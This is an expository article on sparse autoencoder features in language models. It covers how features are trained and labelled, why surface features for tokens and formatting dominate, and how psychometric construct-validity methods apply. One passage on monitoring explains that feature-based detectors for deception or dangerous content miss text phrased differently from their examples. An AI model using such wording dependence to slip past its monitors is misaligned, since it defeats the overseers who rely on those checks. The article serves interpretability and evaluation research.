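# Telling surface-form features from semantic features in learned dictionaries

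## What a learned dictionary contains and why the kind of feature matters

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. A feature is one direction together with the rule that determines how strongly it is active on a given input.

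Some features follow concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge. Many other features follow the form of a text. *Position* (2025), a paper on how well separately trained dictionaries agree, includes features for LaTeX symbols, section breaks in scientific articles and the token "yellow". Users see both kinds of feature through short written descriptions, and often cannot tell from a description which kind it refers to.

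### From text to features

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called the activation. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the list has 4,096 entries. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at "bank" can differ between a sentence about loans and one about rivers.

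The individual entries ("neurons") are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons and each feature is a direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

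Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation at one token. The encoder computes a strength for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Training sets the numbers $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, plus a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

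Training makes the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Templeton and colleagues used this form. They include the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the penalty because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

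A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths at each token, setting the rest to zero. This avoids weakening features that clearly belong, which the penalty does. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept 50 of 65,536 features per token. Neither training objective includes a term for meaning. A direction stays in the dictionary because it helps rebuild activations with few active features.

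A feature fires on a token when its strength there is above zero. In the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, fewer than 300 fired on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Features fire at different strengths. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fires more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Deciding whether a feature is active in a whole passage requires choosing a rule. In their search for false alarms in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted a feature as active only if its highest strength anywhere in the passage exceeded half the maximum from their original reasoning samples.

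### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names, and nobody can name millions of them by hand. Researchers therefore run a large body of text through the model, record where each feature fires most strongly, and ask a language model what the top examples have in common. The answer, usually shortened to a phrase, becomes the feature's label. *SAGE* (2025), an automated system for describing features, prompts the language model to list the patterns it finds before stating hypotheses.

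A second model then scores the description. It can either use the description to predict where the feature will fire in new text, or rate how well the description fits text on which the feature fired. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the strongest activations all closely fitted the descriptions. This method cannot detect text on which the feature should have fired but did not, which they found harder to measure.

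Some labels describe form explicitly. *SAGE* describes one feature of Google's Gemma-2-2B as an "m-final subword detector", meaning that it fires on word pieces that end in m. It also describes a feature in GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model, that peaks on "apartheid" or the fragment "heid", responds moderately to "apart", and activates more when words such as "policy" and "government" are nearby. The natural one-word label, "apartheid", would have concealed nearly all of this, as short labels often do. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, reports a feature labelled "user choices" whose top tokens are "choice" and "choose". The study sensibly offers such labels "as color rather than evidence".

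### How "wait" becomes "backtracking"

Models that reason in writing often produce the word "wait" just before they abandon a line of thought and return to an earlier step. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues call the token a distinctive marker that often signals this backtracking, in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. "Wait" is a cue, a word that usually accompanies a concept but is not the concept itself.

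Suppose a dictionary contains a feature that responds only to the word *wait*. Ma and colleagues use such a feature as an illustration, but they did not measure one. Its strongest examples from reasoning text would be passages like "Wait, that can't be right" and "Wait, I dropped the minus sign". A labelling model that reads twenty of these will find twenty self-corrections and may well label the feature "backtracking". A scoring model that grades more passages from the same source will support that label. Both steps follow the procedure correctly, yet "the word *wait*" would fit the examples equally well. Deciding between the two labels requires different text, such as a recipe that tells the cook to wait ten minutes, or a correction that begins "No, go back to step two".

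Knowing where the feature fires also isn't enough to tell whether it tracks surface form or meaning. The activation at "wait" carries information about the preceding tokens, so a feature that peaks there might respond to the word in any setting or only when it follows an error. Both would produce the same list of top examples.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) published labels of this kind in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They picked 200 features of the DeepSeek model by their activity in a short window around ten words typical of reasoning, and kept 46 after inspecting them by hand. GPT-4o then sorted the 46 into groups, one of which is called "Self-Correction, Backtracking". That label has some support, because GPT-4o worked from what the model wrote when the researchers turned each feature up or down, not from the feature's top examples. But a search that starts from words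 will favour word detectors if the dictionary has any, and Ma and colleagues found that inserting a few tokens was enough to raise the activity of 45% to 90% of the features they had selected for being more active on reasoning text.

### Three problems under one name

When people find that a feature labeled "backtracking" responds to the word "wait", they tend to call it an artifact. The term "artifact" covers three situations that need different responses.

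The feature may be a surface feature, one whose activity is explained by tokens, punctuation, formatting, script or fixed phrases, and the model may really represent and use it. There is nothing wrong with such a feature, since a model that predicts the next token has to track whether it is inside a formula and which language it is writing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes one project that strengthens language identity to control the language of a model's output and another that removes it so that a search engine can match documents across languages. The survey also notes that a lexical feature need not survive word substitution. If a feature is labelled "the token *yellow*" and doesn't activate on "jaune", that is evidence for the label.

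A dictionary artifact is a pattern that comes from the training of the dictionary rather than from structure that the model learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In absorption, a general feature such as "starts with S" fails to fire on "short" because a narrower feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. The model may represent the initial letter of "short" perfectly well, with the gap only in the dictionary. Dictionaries also contain duplicate features and features that never fire. Retraining a dictionary from a different random starting point often recovers fewer than half of its features, although frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. In a larger dictionary, a muddled "bank" feature may split neatly into investment banks and river banks, or into detectors for the token "bank" in any context. The remedy for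 problems like these is to use another dictionary or compare several.

The remaining case is a wrong label on a sound feature, as in the "wait" example. The feature does one thing consistently and the model may well rely on it, so only the label is wrong. Relabeling the feature is easy, provided someone notices the error. These faults can also occur together. For example, a feature with an absorption gap can have a label that would be too ambitious even without the gap.

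### What depends on telling them apart

For browsing a dictionary, a loose label does little harm. The trouble starts when someone builds on it.

One use of a feature is monitoring, in which a program reads the feature's strength while the model runs and raises an alarm above some threshold. If the monitor is meant to detect backtracking but the feature tracks the word "wait", it will raise an alarm on the recipe and miss "No, go back to step two". The miss rate is the share of passages containing the concept on which the feature does not fire, and the false-alarm rate is the share of passages without the concept on which it does. Both rates can look very low on test passages that share the wording of the original examples. Ma and colleagues examined a feature in Gemma-3-4B that fired on a worked sum about a girl giving away stickers, written in the "Initially, I need to" style, and on an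 account of someone who "first comprehensively filtered the water supply". It did not fire when a language model restated the sticker sum in plain declarative sentences. This dependence on phrasing is an inconvenience when monitoring for backtracking. It is more serious for deception and dangerous content, which researchers connected with features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, because the monitor would miss any person or model that phrased things differently.

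The other use is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activation while the model writes:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how hard to push on a feature. Pushing on a word detector makes the word more likely, but the behaviour associated with that word may not follow. In a small example from Fang and colleagues, they raised the probability of words typical of checking an answer by another method, without using any feature. The model wrote "let me check m=another value" but continued with the method it was already using. Ma and colleagues note that extra "wait"s may also lead to real corrections, because the model already tends to correct itself after that word. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the feature represents the behaviour.

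Features can do more than promote particular words. When Fang and colleagues steered with selected features instead, the model did switch approach in the same example. Across competition mathematics problems, three judging models voted that the steered text showed the intended strategy more clearly than unsteered text in 76% of cases, against 41% for boosting keywords. However, the dictionaries in this comparison were applied to the model's last layer, where little remains to compute except the choice of the next token. An edit there is close to raising and lowering the scores of many words at once, so the result may partly mean that a broad push on vocabulary works better than a narrow one. That explanation fits less well with their additional test on Qwen3-8B, where features from about layer 20 onwards also gave strong control.

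### From single neurons to a qualified verdict

The underlying mathematics is sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to decompose natural images. In 2022 and 2023 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still studying single neurons, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Late in 2023 Anthropic reported readable features from a one-layer model, and other groups did similar work on small models. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues showed that the method scaled to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product at the time, and OpenAI trained dictionaries on GPT-4. Public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 followed the same year, so outsiders could check claims. By 2025 the method had reached DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reported features that reconstruct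 core behaviours "such as backtracking".

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues treats sparse autoencoders as a standard tool with systematic failures. It recommends that researchers publish what share of features are dead or duplicated and how stable the features are across random seeds, and that they test by intervention whether a feature affects what the model does. It suggests that supervised methods may be more reliable for a concept chosen in advance. One such method is a probe, a simple classifier that learns the concept from labelled examples. The survey also advises researchers to present their features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, not as the true one. This is partly because different sparse combinations of a dictionary's directions can add up to the same activation when those directions overlap heavily, and heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in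 large language models.

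## Why training produces token, punctuation and formatting features

Dictionaries learn features for commas, bracketed numbers and word endings, even though the training objective favours neither wording nor meaning. Dictionary training may produce these features for three reasons: short token sequences dominate the examples, the sparsity penalty favours compact patterns over diffuse ones, and frequent patterns get features before rare ones. A rival explanation is that the features come from the language model, which may contain a lot of surface information because predicting text requires it.

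### Short sequences dominate the examples

A dictionary trains on one activation per token. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that standard methods treat these activations as independent samples and ignore their order. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) examines how this affects the mix of training examples.

In a model like GPT-2, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the first token of a text depends on that token alone. Every text that opens with "The" therefore supplies an identical training example. Activations at later positions vary more because more tokens precede them, but common short sequences also recur there. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many of these sequences occur over a million times more often than an arbitrary sequence of the same length. The training loss averages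 over tokens, so an error on a common sequence adds far more to the loss in total than the same error on a rare one.

This imbalance matters more because the same last few words tend to produce similar activations in different texts. When Dooms and Wilhelm cut GPT-2 small's context to the last three tokens, the result was generally close to the full activation, in late layers as well as early ones. They also compared activations from whole prompts with the activation that each vocabulary token produces on its own. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one, such as the same word with a capital letter. This held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

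Giving a common token its own direction is therefore an easy way to lower the loss. In a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs (the two groups overlap). They also read the first 21 features of the layer-8 dictionary by hand and judged more than half of them uninteresting. The 21 include separate features for "Pier", "told" and "With", and others that respond to reference numbers in brackets and to the "s" in "20s". Punctuation and layout fit the same explanation, since double line breaks, a full stop before a line break and ", and" are among the most common pairs, and the dictionary reconstructs them with comparatively low error.

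A minority of features in layer 8 did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these looked more semantic on inspection.

Dooms and Wilhelm offer the imbalance as a hypothesis. Reconstruction error does fall as a token becomes more common, as they would expect, but testing the hypothesis directly would require retraining the dictionary on text with token frequencies evened out. They also used an old, small model, GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters in 12 layers.

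Studies of newer models use different criteria, and their numbers are not directly comparable with these. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied a much stricter test. One whole word, with its close variants, had to make up at least 60% of a feature's 20 most strongly activating tokens, and the second-highest activation had to be at least 30% below the highest. In GPT-2 small, 364 features passed. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48%, against 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B, but they divide a count from all layers by the number of features in one layer. As a share of all the features in GPT-2's twelve layers, 364 is about 0.12%.

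The gap between 0.12% and 35% comes mostly from different definitions of a token feature. Dooms and Wilhelm can count a feature that fires on "weeks", "months" and "years", while the stricter test excludes it. Dropping only the whole-word requirement raises the GPT-2 count from 364 to 4,227, so most single-token features respond to word pieces or to other tokens without a leading space.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 features at random from a dictionary for layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and showed a judge ten strong examples of each, all from different documents. A feature passed if a stable meaning or function explained at least six of the ten and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. Only 172 passed. The other 828 are not all surface features, because features with no discernible pattern also fail.

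The 2025 percentages for GPT-2 should not be applied to current models, but the imbalance in token frequencies behind them probably exists in those models too. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) finds that token frequencies become more uneven as vocabularies grow, across the common range of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and many newer models use larger ones.

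### Sparsity keeps the cue and drops the variation

Imbalance concerns the data. Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty would favour cues even if the dictionary already contained every direction it needed. They prove this for a simplified activation, which can stand for a passage in which a model backtracks after writing "wait":

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the cue, which is the same in every such passage. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ covers everything that differs between passages with the same kind of content, such as phrasing and the way the steps divide up. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ further directions. All $k$ directions are perpendicular to each other, and the dictionary $\mathbf{W}$ has exactly one feature for each. The only thing left to choose is the strengths $\mathbf{z}$,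 which minimize

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, the problem splits into a separate one for each direction. The solution moves each coordinate of $\mathbf{h}$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes exactly zero.

Take $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so that the cue and the variation have equal energy (squared length) and the cutoff is 0.1. The cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, and it keeps 0.81 of its energy. The variation has the same total energy, but if 400 directions share it, a typical coordinate is only 0.05. Most of these coordinates fall below the cutoff and disappear. The theorem gives an upper limit on the energy that survives, on average:

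$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{energy recovered from the variation}\right] \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the cutoff divided by the typical size of one coordinate. The bound is loose, and the last column of the table gives the exact expected value under the same assumptions.

| Directions sharing the variation ($k-1$) | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Upper bound on energy kept | Exact expected energy kept |
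|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The cue keeps 0.81 in every row. The difference arises because the penalty adds up sizes while the error adds up squares. Representing either the cue or the variation in full removes 1 from the error, but the cue adds only 0.2 to the penalty, while the variation, spread over 400 directions, adds about 3.2.

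Dictionaries that keep a fixed number $K$ of features per token have no such penalty, so the argument is weaker for them. Ma and colleagues show that the recovered share of the variation is at most $K\,(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2)/(k-1)$. With $K = 50$ and 900 directions, this bound is 0.94, which rules out almost nothing. Keeping the 50 largest of 900 such coordinates would in fact recover about 30% of the energy, provided nothing else in the passage needed those 50 places, but the cue would still be recovered in full.

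The model does not explain how training finds the directions, and it assumes an encoder that always picks the best strengths. Real dictionaries contain many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so some features could cover common combinations within the variation. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of SAE training.

The theorem depends most on the assumption that $\mathbf{g}$ averages to zero, meaning that backtracking passages share nothing except the cue. If a language model did have a common direction for backtracking, present whatever the wording, that direction would be as compact and stable as the one for "wait", and the penalty would not favor one over the other. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which fires on pictures as well as text, suggests that some concepts do have such a direction. The theorem therefore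 predicts surface features only where the cue is compact and the meaning is diffuse. Experiments have to settle whether this is true of reasoning or deception.

### Frequent patterns get features first

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so we can't count how many a dictionary has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 features. The dictionaries had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, matching the artificial data.

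In the more realistic version of the experiment, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 examples and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. Korznikov and colleagues trained four standard designs, each of which explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features on every example, recovered 43%.

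A dictionary can miss over 90% of the features and still reconstruct fairly well because the frequent ones account for much of the activity. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of it.

A second version gave every feature the same frequency, one example in 160. TopK then recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, although explained variance was still around 0.67. For TopK, uneven frequencies alone cut recovery from 99.9% to 43%, which is the clearest evidence in the experiment that frequency matters. The other three designs failed even with equal frequencies, so they had a separate problem. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a softer limit on the number of active features gives training more freedom to settle on a different decomposition.

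Their features are random directions with no wording or meaning, and they fire independently of each other, unlike real features. Using this result to explain surface features also requires showing that real dictionaries favour frequent patterns and that surface patterns are the frequent ones.

Evidence from a commercial model supports the first of these. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept had its own feature in Claude 3 Sonnet depended closely on how often it occurred in text resembling the training data. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed was similar across different kinds of concept. By their estimate, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features to have its own, whereas a comma occurs every few dozen tokens and so needs a far smaller one. They add that the activation may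 still represent a concept that lacks its own feature, because several related features can express it together.

Single words seem to follow a similar rule, although Cho and colleagues interpret their data differently. Of the single-word features in GPT-2's first layer, 5.7% belong to the 1,000 most frequent tokens, 66.5% to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, and 27.8% to rarer tokens. Cho and colleagues call the middle band a "Goldilocks zone" and suggest that the most common words depend more on context. But the top band contains roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 9,000 in the middle band and 40,000 in the rare band. Per token, the top band has nearly as many features as the middle one, and both have eight to eleven times as many as the rare band. This looks more like a frequency threshold than a preference for the middle band, though the top band contains only about 19 features.

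Frequency alone does not separate form from meaning, because topics such as politics and sport are also common, and training favors learning them early too. Form features have the further advantage that a comma or a line break produces much the same activation each time, while a topic can appear in many different activations. The arguments from frequency and from sparsity therefore reinforce each other.

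### What a larger dictionary or a deeper layer changes

A larger dictionary may use its extra features to represent individual tokens rather than meaning. In GPT-2, Dooms and Wilhelm found that small dictionaries had no room for individual tokens, medium ones had features that each covered several tokens, and large ones had features for specific tokens.

Other measurements suggest that the proportions barely change as dictionaries grow. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found 158 single-token features in a dictionary of 16,000 and 654 in one of 65,000, or about 1% both times. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, however, the share rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as the width grew eightfold. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, counted features that respond alike to two senses of a word, such as the financial and the river "bank". These made up 18% to 32% of the active features in GPT-2,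 and quadrupling the dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 features left the share almost unchanged. This share is best read as an upper limit on word-form features, because a feature can respond alike to both senses without detecting any particular word. One feature they describe fires on 47.5% of all inputs.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports the same stability in a much larger model, Gemma-3-27B. Script had the most influence on which features were active, followed by wording, language and meaning, and this order stayed nearly the same when the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 262,000 features.

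*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that when a broad feature splits into narrow ones as a dictionary grows, the broad feature should return alongside them once the dictionary is large enough and the sparsity level is suitable. If that is right, larger dictionaries could recover the general concepts that mid-sized ones lose, provided the sparsity is chosen well.

Depth has a clearer effect, up to a point. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measured how much of the preceding text a feature depends on. For each place where the feature fires, they compute how sensitive its strength is to a small change in every earlier token and in the current one. They turn these sensitivities into shares $p(t)$ that add up to 1 and take the entropy:

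$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

A feature that depends on one token scores 0, and a feature that draws equally on 64 tokens scores 6. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the average score rises until about layers 13 to 16 and then levels off. The same pattern appeared in tests on other models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters.

Moving to a later layer reduces surface features at first but does not eliminate them. GPT-2 is a misleading example because 91% of its single-word features are in the first layer. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that no layer held more than 6% of the model's single-word features.

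Late layers also contain a different kind of token feature, which makes particular output tokens more likely. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used only the weights to estimate which tokens activate each feature and which tokens it makes the model more likely to write. In Llama-3.1-8B, features tied to a cluster of input tokens are common in the first layers and almost gone after the first third of the network. Features tied to a cluster of output tokens start near zero and make up more than half of the final layer. In Gemma-2, which uses the same table of vectors to read and write tokens, both kinds of feature are common in the first and last layers and less common in the middle. Liu and Deng call all of these features "semantic". That label is too broad, because although one of their examples groups freezing, ice and refrigeration, another covers little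 more than "Ex", "ex" and "EX".

*ScopeSAE* (2026), a method that chooses a layer separately for each token, gives another reason not to assume that deeper features are more semantic. It took 40.1% of its token-level and syntactic features from the deepest third of the layers it covered and 25.5% from the shallowest third. The shallowest third supplied 74.7% of its features for concepts that hold across different words. The method picks layers by how much they affect the model's prediction, so these shares show that token information can matter most in a late layer, but not where each kind of feature is most numerous.

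### Does predicting text require surface features anyway?

The explanations above might be irrelevant if next-token prediction gives the language model itself many surface features. A faithful dictionary would then contain many of them however well it was trained.

The best evidence for this view comes from neuron activity, measured without a learned dictionary. Ait Hou and Hwa compared this activity on pairs of sentences built around 407 words with several meanings. Some pairs used the same word in different senses, and others used synonyms with the same sense. In nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity overlapped more when the sentences shared a word than when they shared a sense. For Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared sense. The gap shrank with depth but did not reach zero in any layer they tested.

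Models also use this information. Cho and colleagues subtracted single-token features from the activation and measured the model's score for the matching token. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, the score fell significantly more than with comparison features in 178 of 208 layers. They had picked the single-token features because these point towards a token's vector, which could make some of the drop automatic. When they compared them with other features that point the same way, the difference was still significant in eight of nine cases.

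The depth results are also consistent with these features coming mainly from the model's activations rather than from the dictionary's training method. Lin and colleagues measured the reach of the model's activations without a dictionary and found that the reach of the features at the same layer broadly follows it. Cho and colleagues compared eight dictionaries of the same size on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that six had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token features. If the training method were the main cause, the designs would probably differ more. However, the other two had about 0.4%, and all eight learn by reconstructing one token's activation at a time, so the comparison cannot rule out a cause that they share.

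Wang and colleagues averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained a dictionary of the same size on the averages, using the same layer and text. The share of features that passed their test for meaning rose from 17.2% to 34.8%, so the model alone does not determine that share. But averaging cancels much of what is specific to single tokens, so the new dictionary had less surface information to describe.

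Both explanations are probably right, because they answer different questions. The neuron and subtraction results explain why there are surface features to find. Training helps explain why a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries uses so few of them for meaning. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, every feature was equally real, but the dictionaries still found mainly the frequent ones. The absence of a semantic feature from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

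## How psychologists separate what a test measures from how it measures

The strength of a feature can depend on both what a text is about and how it is worded. Similarly, a questionnaire score reflects both a person's attitudes and how that person tends to answer questionnaires. Ratings are subject to the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences every judgement. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite an example that Edward Thorndike gave in 1920. Ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Thorndike thought this unreasonably high for two such different qualities, but his only basis for that judgement was common sense.

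### Construct validity

An employer can check a typing test by watching people type, but no single observation settles how anxious a person is, so checking an anxiety questionnaire takes other evidence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out what that evidence could be. They call an attribute like anxiety a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct.

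Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to use X for predicting sweating, but not to claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, since it might instead measure academic ambition, which would also make failure upsetting. They therefore add that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X is also nearly unrelated to social class, career aims and values, which makes it hard to argue that it measures ambition.

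A test can also be suspect if its scores match an outside measure too closely. Churchgoers and other people should have different average scores on a scale of attitudes to the church, but their scores should overlap, because attendance is only a rough sign of attitude. Cronbach and Meehl would likewise suspect an intelligence item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren.

A new measure can also replace the standard it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent and fitted better with other regularities, such as melting points, so today we trust them over touch. Intelligence tests, which were first checked against teachers' judgements, had a similar history.

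A single correlation between two tests of the same construct is hard to interpret. If it is lower than expected, the problem may be in either test or in the construct itself, and if it is as high as expected, the tests may still have only their format in common.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and looking at all the correlations together. They illustrated this with invented numbers for traits A, B and C. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* makes the numbers easier to follow by treating them as a study of schoolchildren. Trait A is self-esteem, B is self-disclosure (how readily a child talks about personal matters) and C is locus of control (how far a child believes that events depend on the child's own actions). Method 1 is a written test, method 2 is a teacher's rating and method 3 is a parent's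 rating.

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (test) | (.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | .51 | (.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | | | | |
| A2 (teacher) | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | | | | |
| B2 | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | | | | |
| C2 | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) | | | |
| A3 (parent) | **.56** | .22 | .11 | **.67** | .42 | .33 | (.94) | | |
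| B3 | .23 | **.58** | .12 | .43 | **.66** | .34 | .67 | (.92) | |
| C3 | .11 | .11 | **.45** | .34 | .32 | **.58** | .58 | .60 | (.85) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, meaning the agreement between two measurements of the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible. The values in bold are correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske use four rules to read such a table.

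The bold values should be clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously. Here they range from .45 to .67, so the methods agree well enough to provide convergent evidence. The other three rules concern discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different traits are distinct.

Each bold value should exceed the plain values in its row and column within the same three-by-three block, because the plain values are correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. For example, the self-esteem test and the teacher's rating of self-esteem correlate at .57, which exceeds the .22 and .11 below it and the .22 and .09 beside it. Every bold value in the table meets this requirement. Campbell and Fiske remark that the requirement looks too obvious to need stating, yet published tests often fail it.

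A measure should also correlate more highly with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of different traits. The written test meets this standard, though narrowly for self-esteem, where it correlates at .57 and .56 with the ratings of self-esteem and at .51 and .38 with the written tests of the other two traits. The ratings don't meet it. The teacher's rating of self-esteem correlates at .68 with the teacher's rating of self-disclosure, but at .57 with the written test of self-esteem. The gap is wider for locus of control, where the teacher's rating correlates at .59 and .58 with the teacher's other two ratings, but at .46 with the written test. A child whom the teacher rates highly on one quality tends to get high ratings on all three.

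Finally, the pattern of correlations between traits should be the same whatever the method. This rule holds, because A and B are the most closely related pair in every part of the table. Trochim adds that the A–B correlation is about twice those involving C, but that is true only when one trait is measured by the written test and the other by a rating. Among the teacher's ratings, the A–B correlation is .68, and those involving C are .59 and .58.

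The plain values are higher in the block that compares teachers with parents (.32 to .43) than in the blocks that compare either of them with the test (roughly .10 to .23). Campbell and Fiske attribute such a rise to a method component that the two methods share, which also raises the bold values. The strength of the evidence depends on how far a bold value exceeds the values around it, so an agreement of .67 between two kinds of rater is not better evidence than one of .57 between a rater and a test.

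Published data looked worse than the invented table. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at .87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as high as each measure correlated with itself when repeated. Hunger on the wheel correlated at only .48 with hunger in an obstruction box. In another study, which measured attitudes by interview, attitude to one's father correlated about equally with attitude to one's boss (.64) and attitude to peers (.65), so the .64 may not reflect a general attitude to authority. The interview measure of attitude to the boss correlated at −.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitude.

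Campbell and Fiske found their best example in ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists by themselves and their teammates. The trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at .46 with their teammates' ratings of it, but slightly more, at .48, with their teammates' ratings of their talkativeness.

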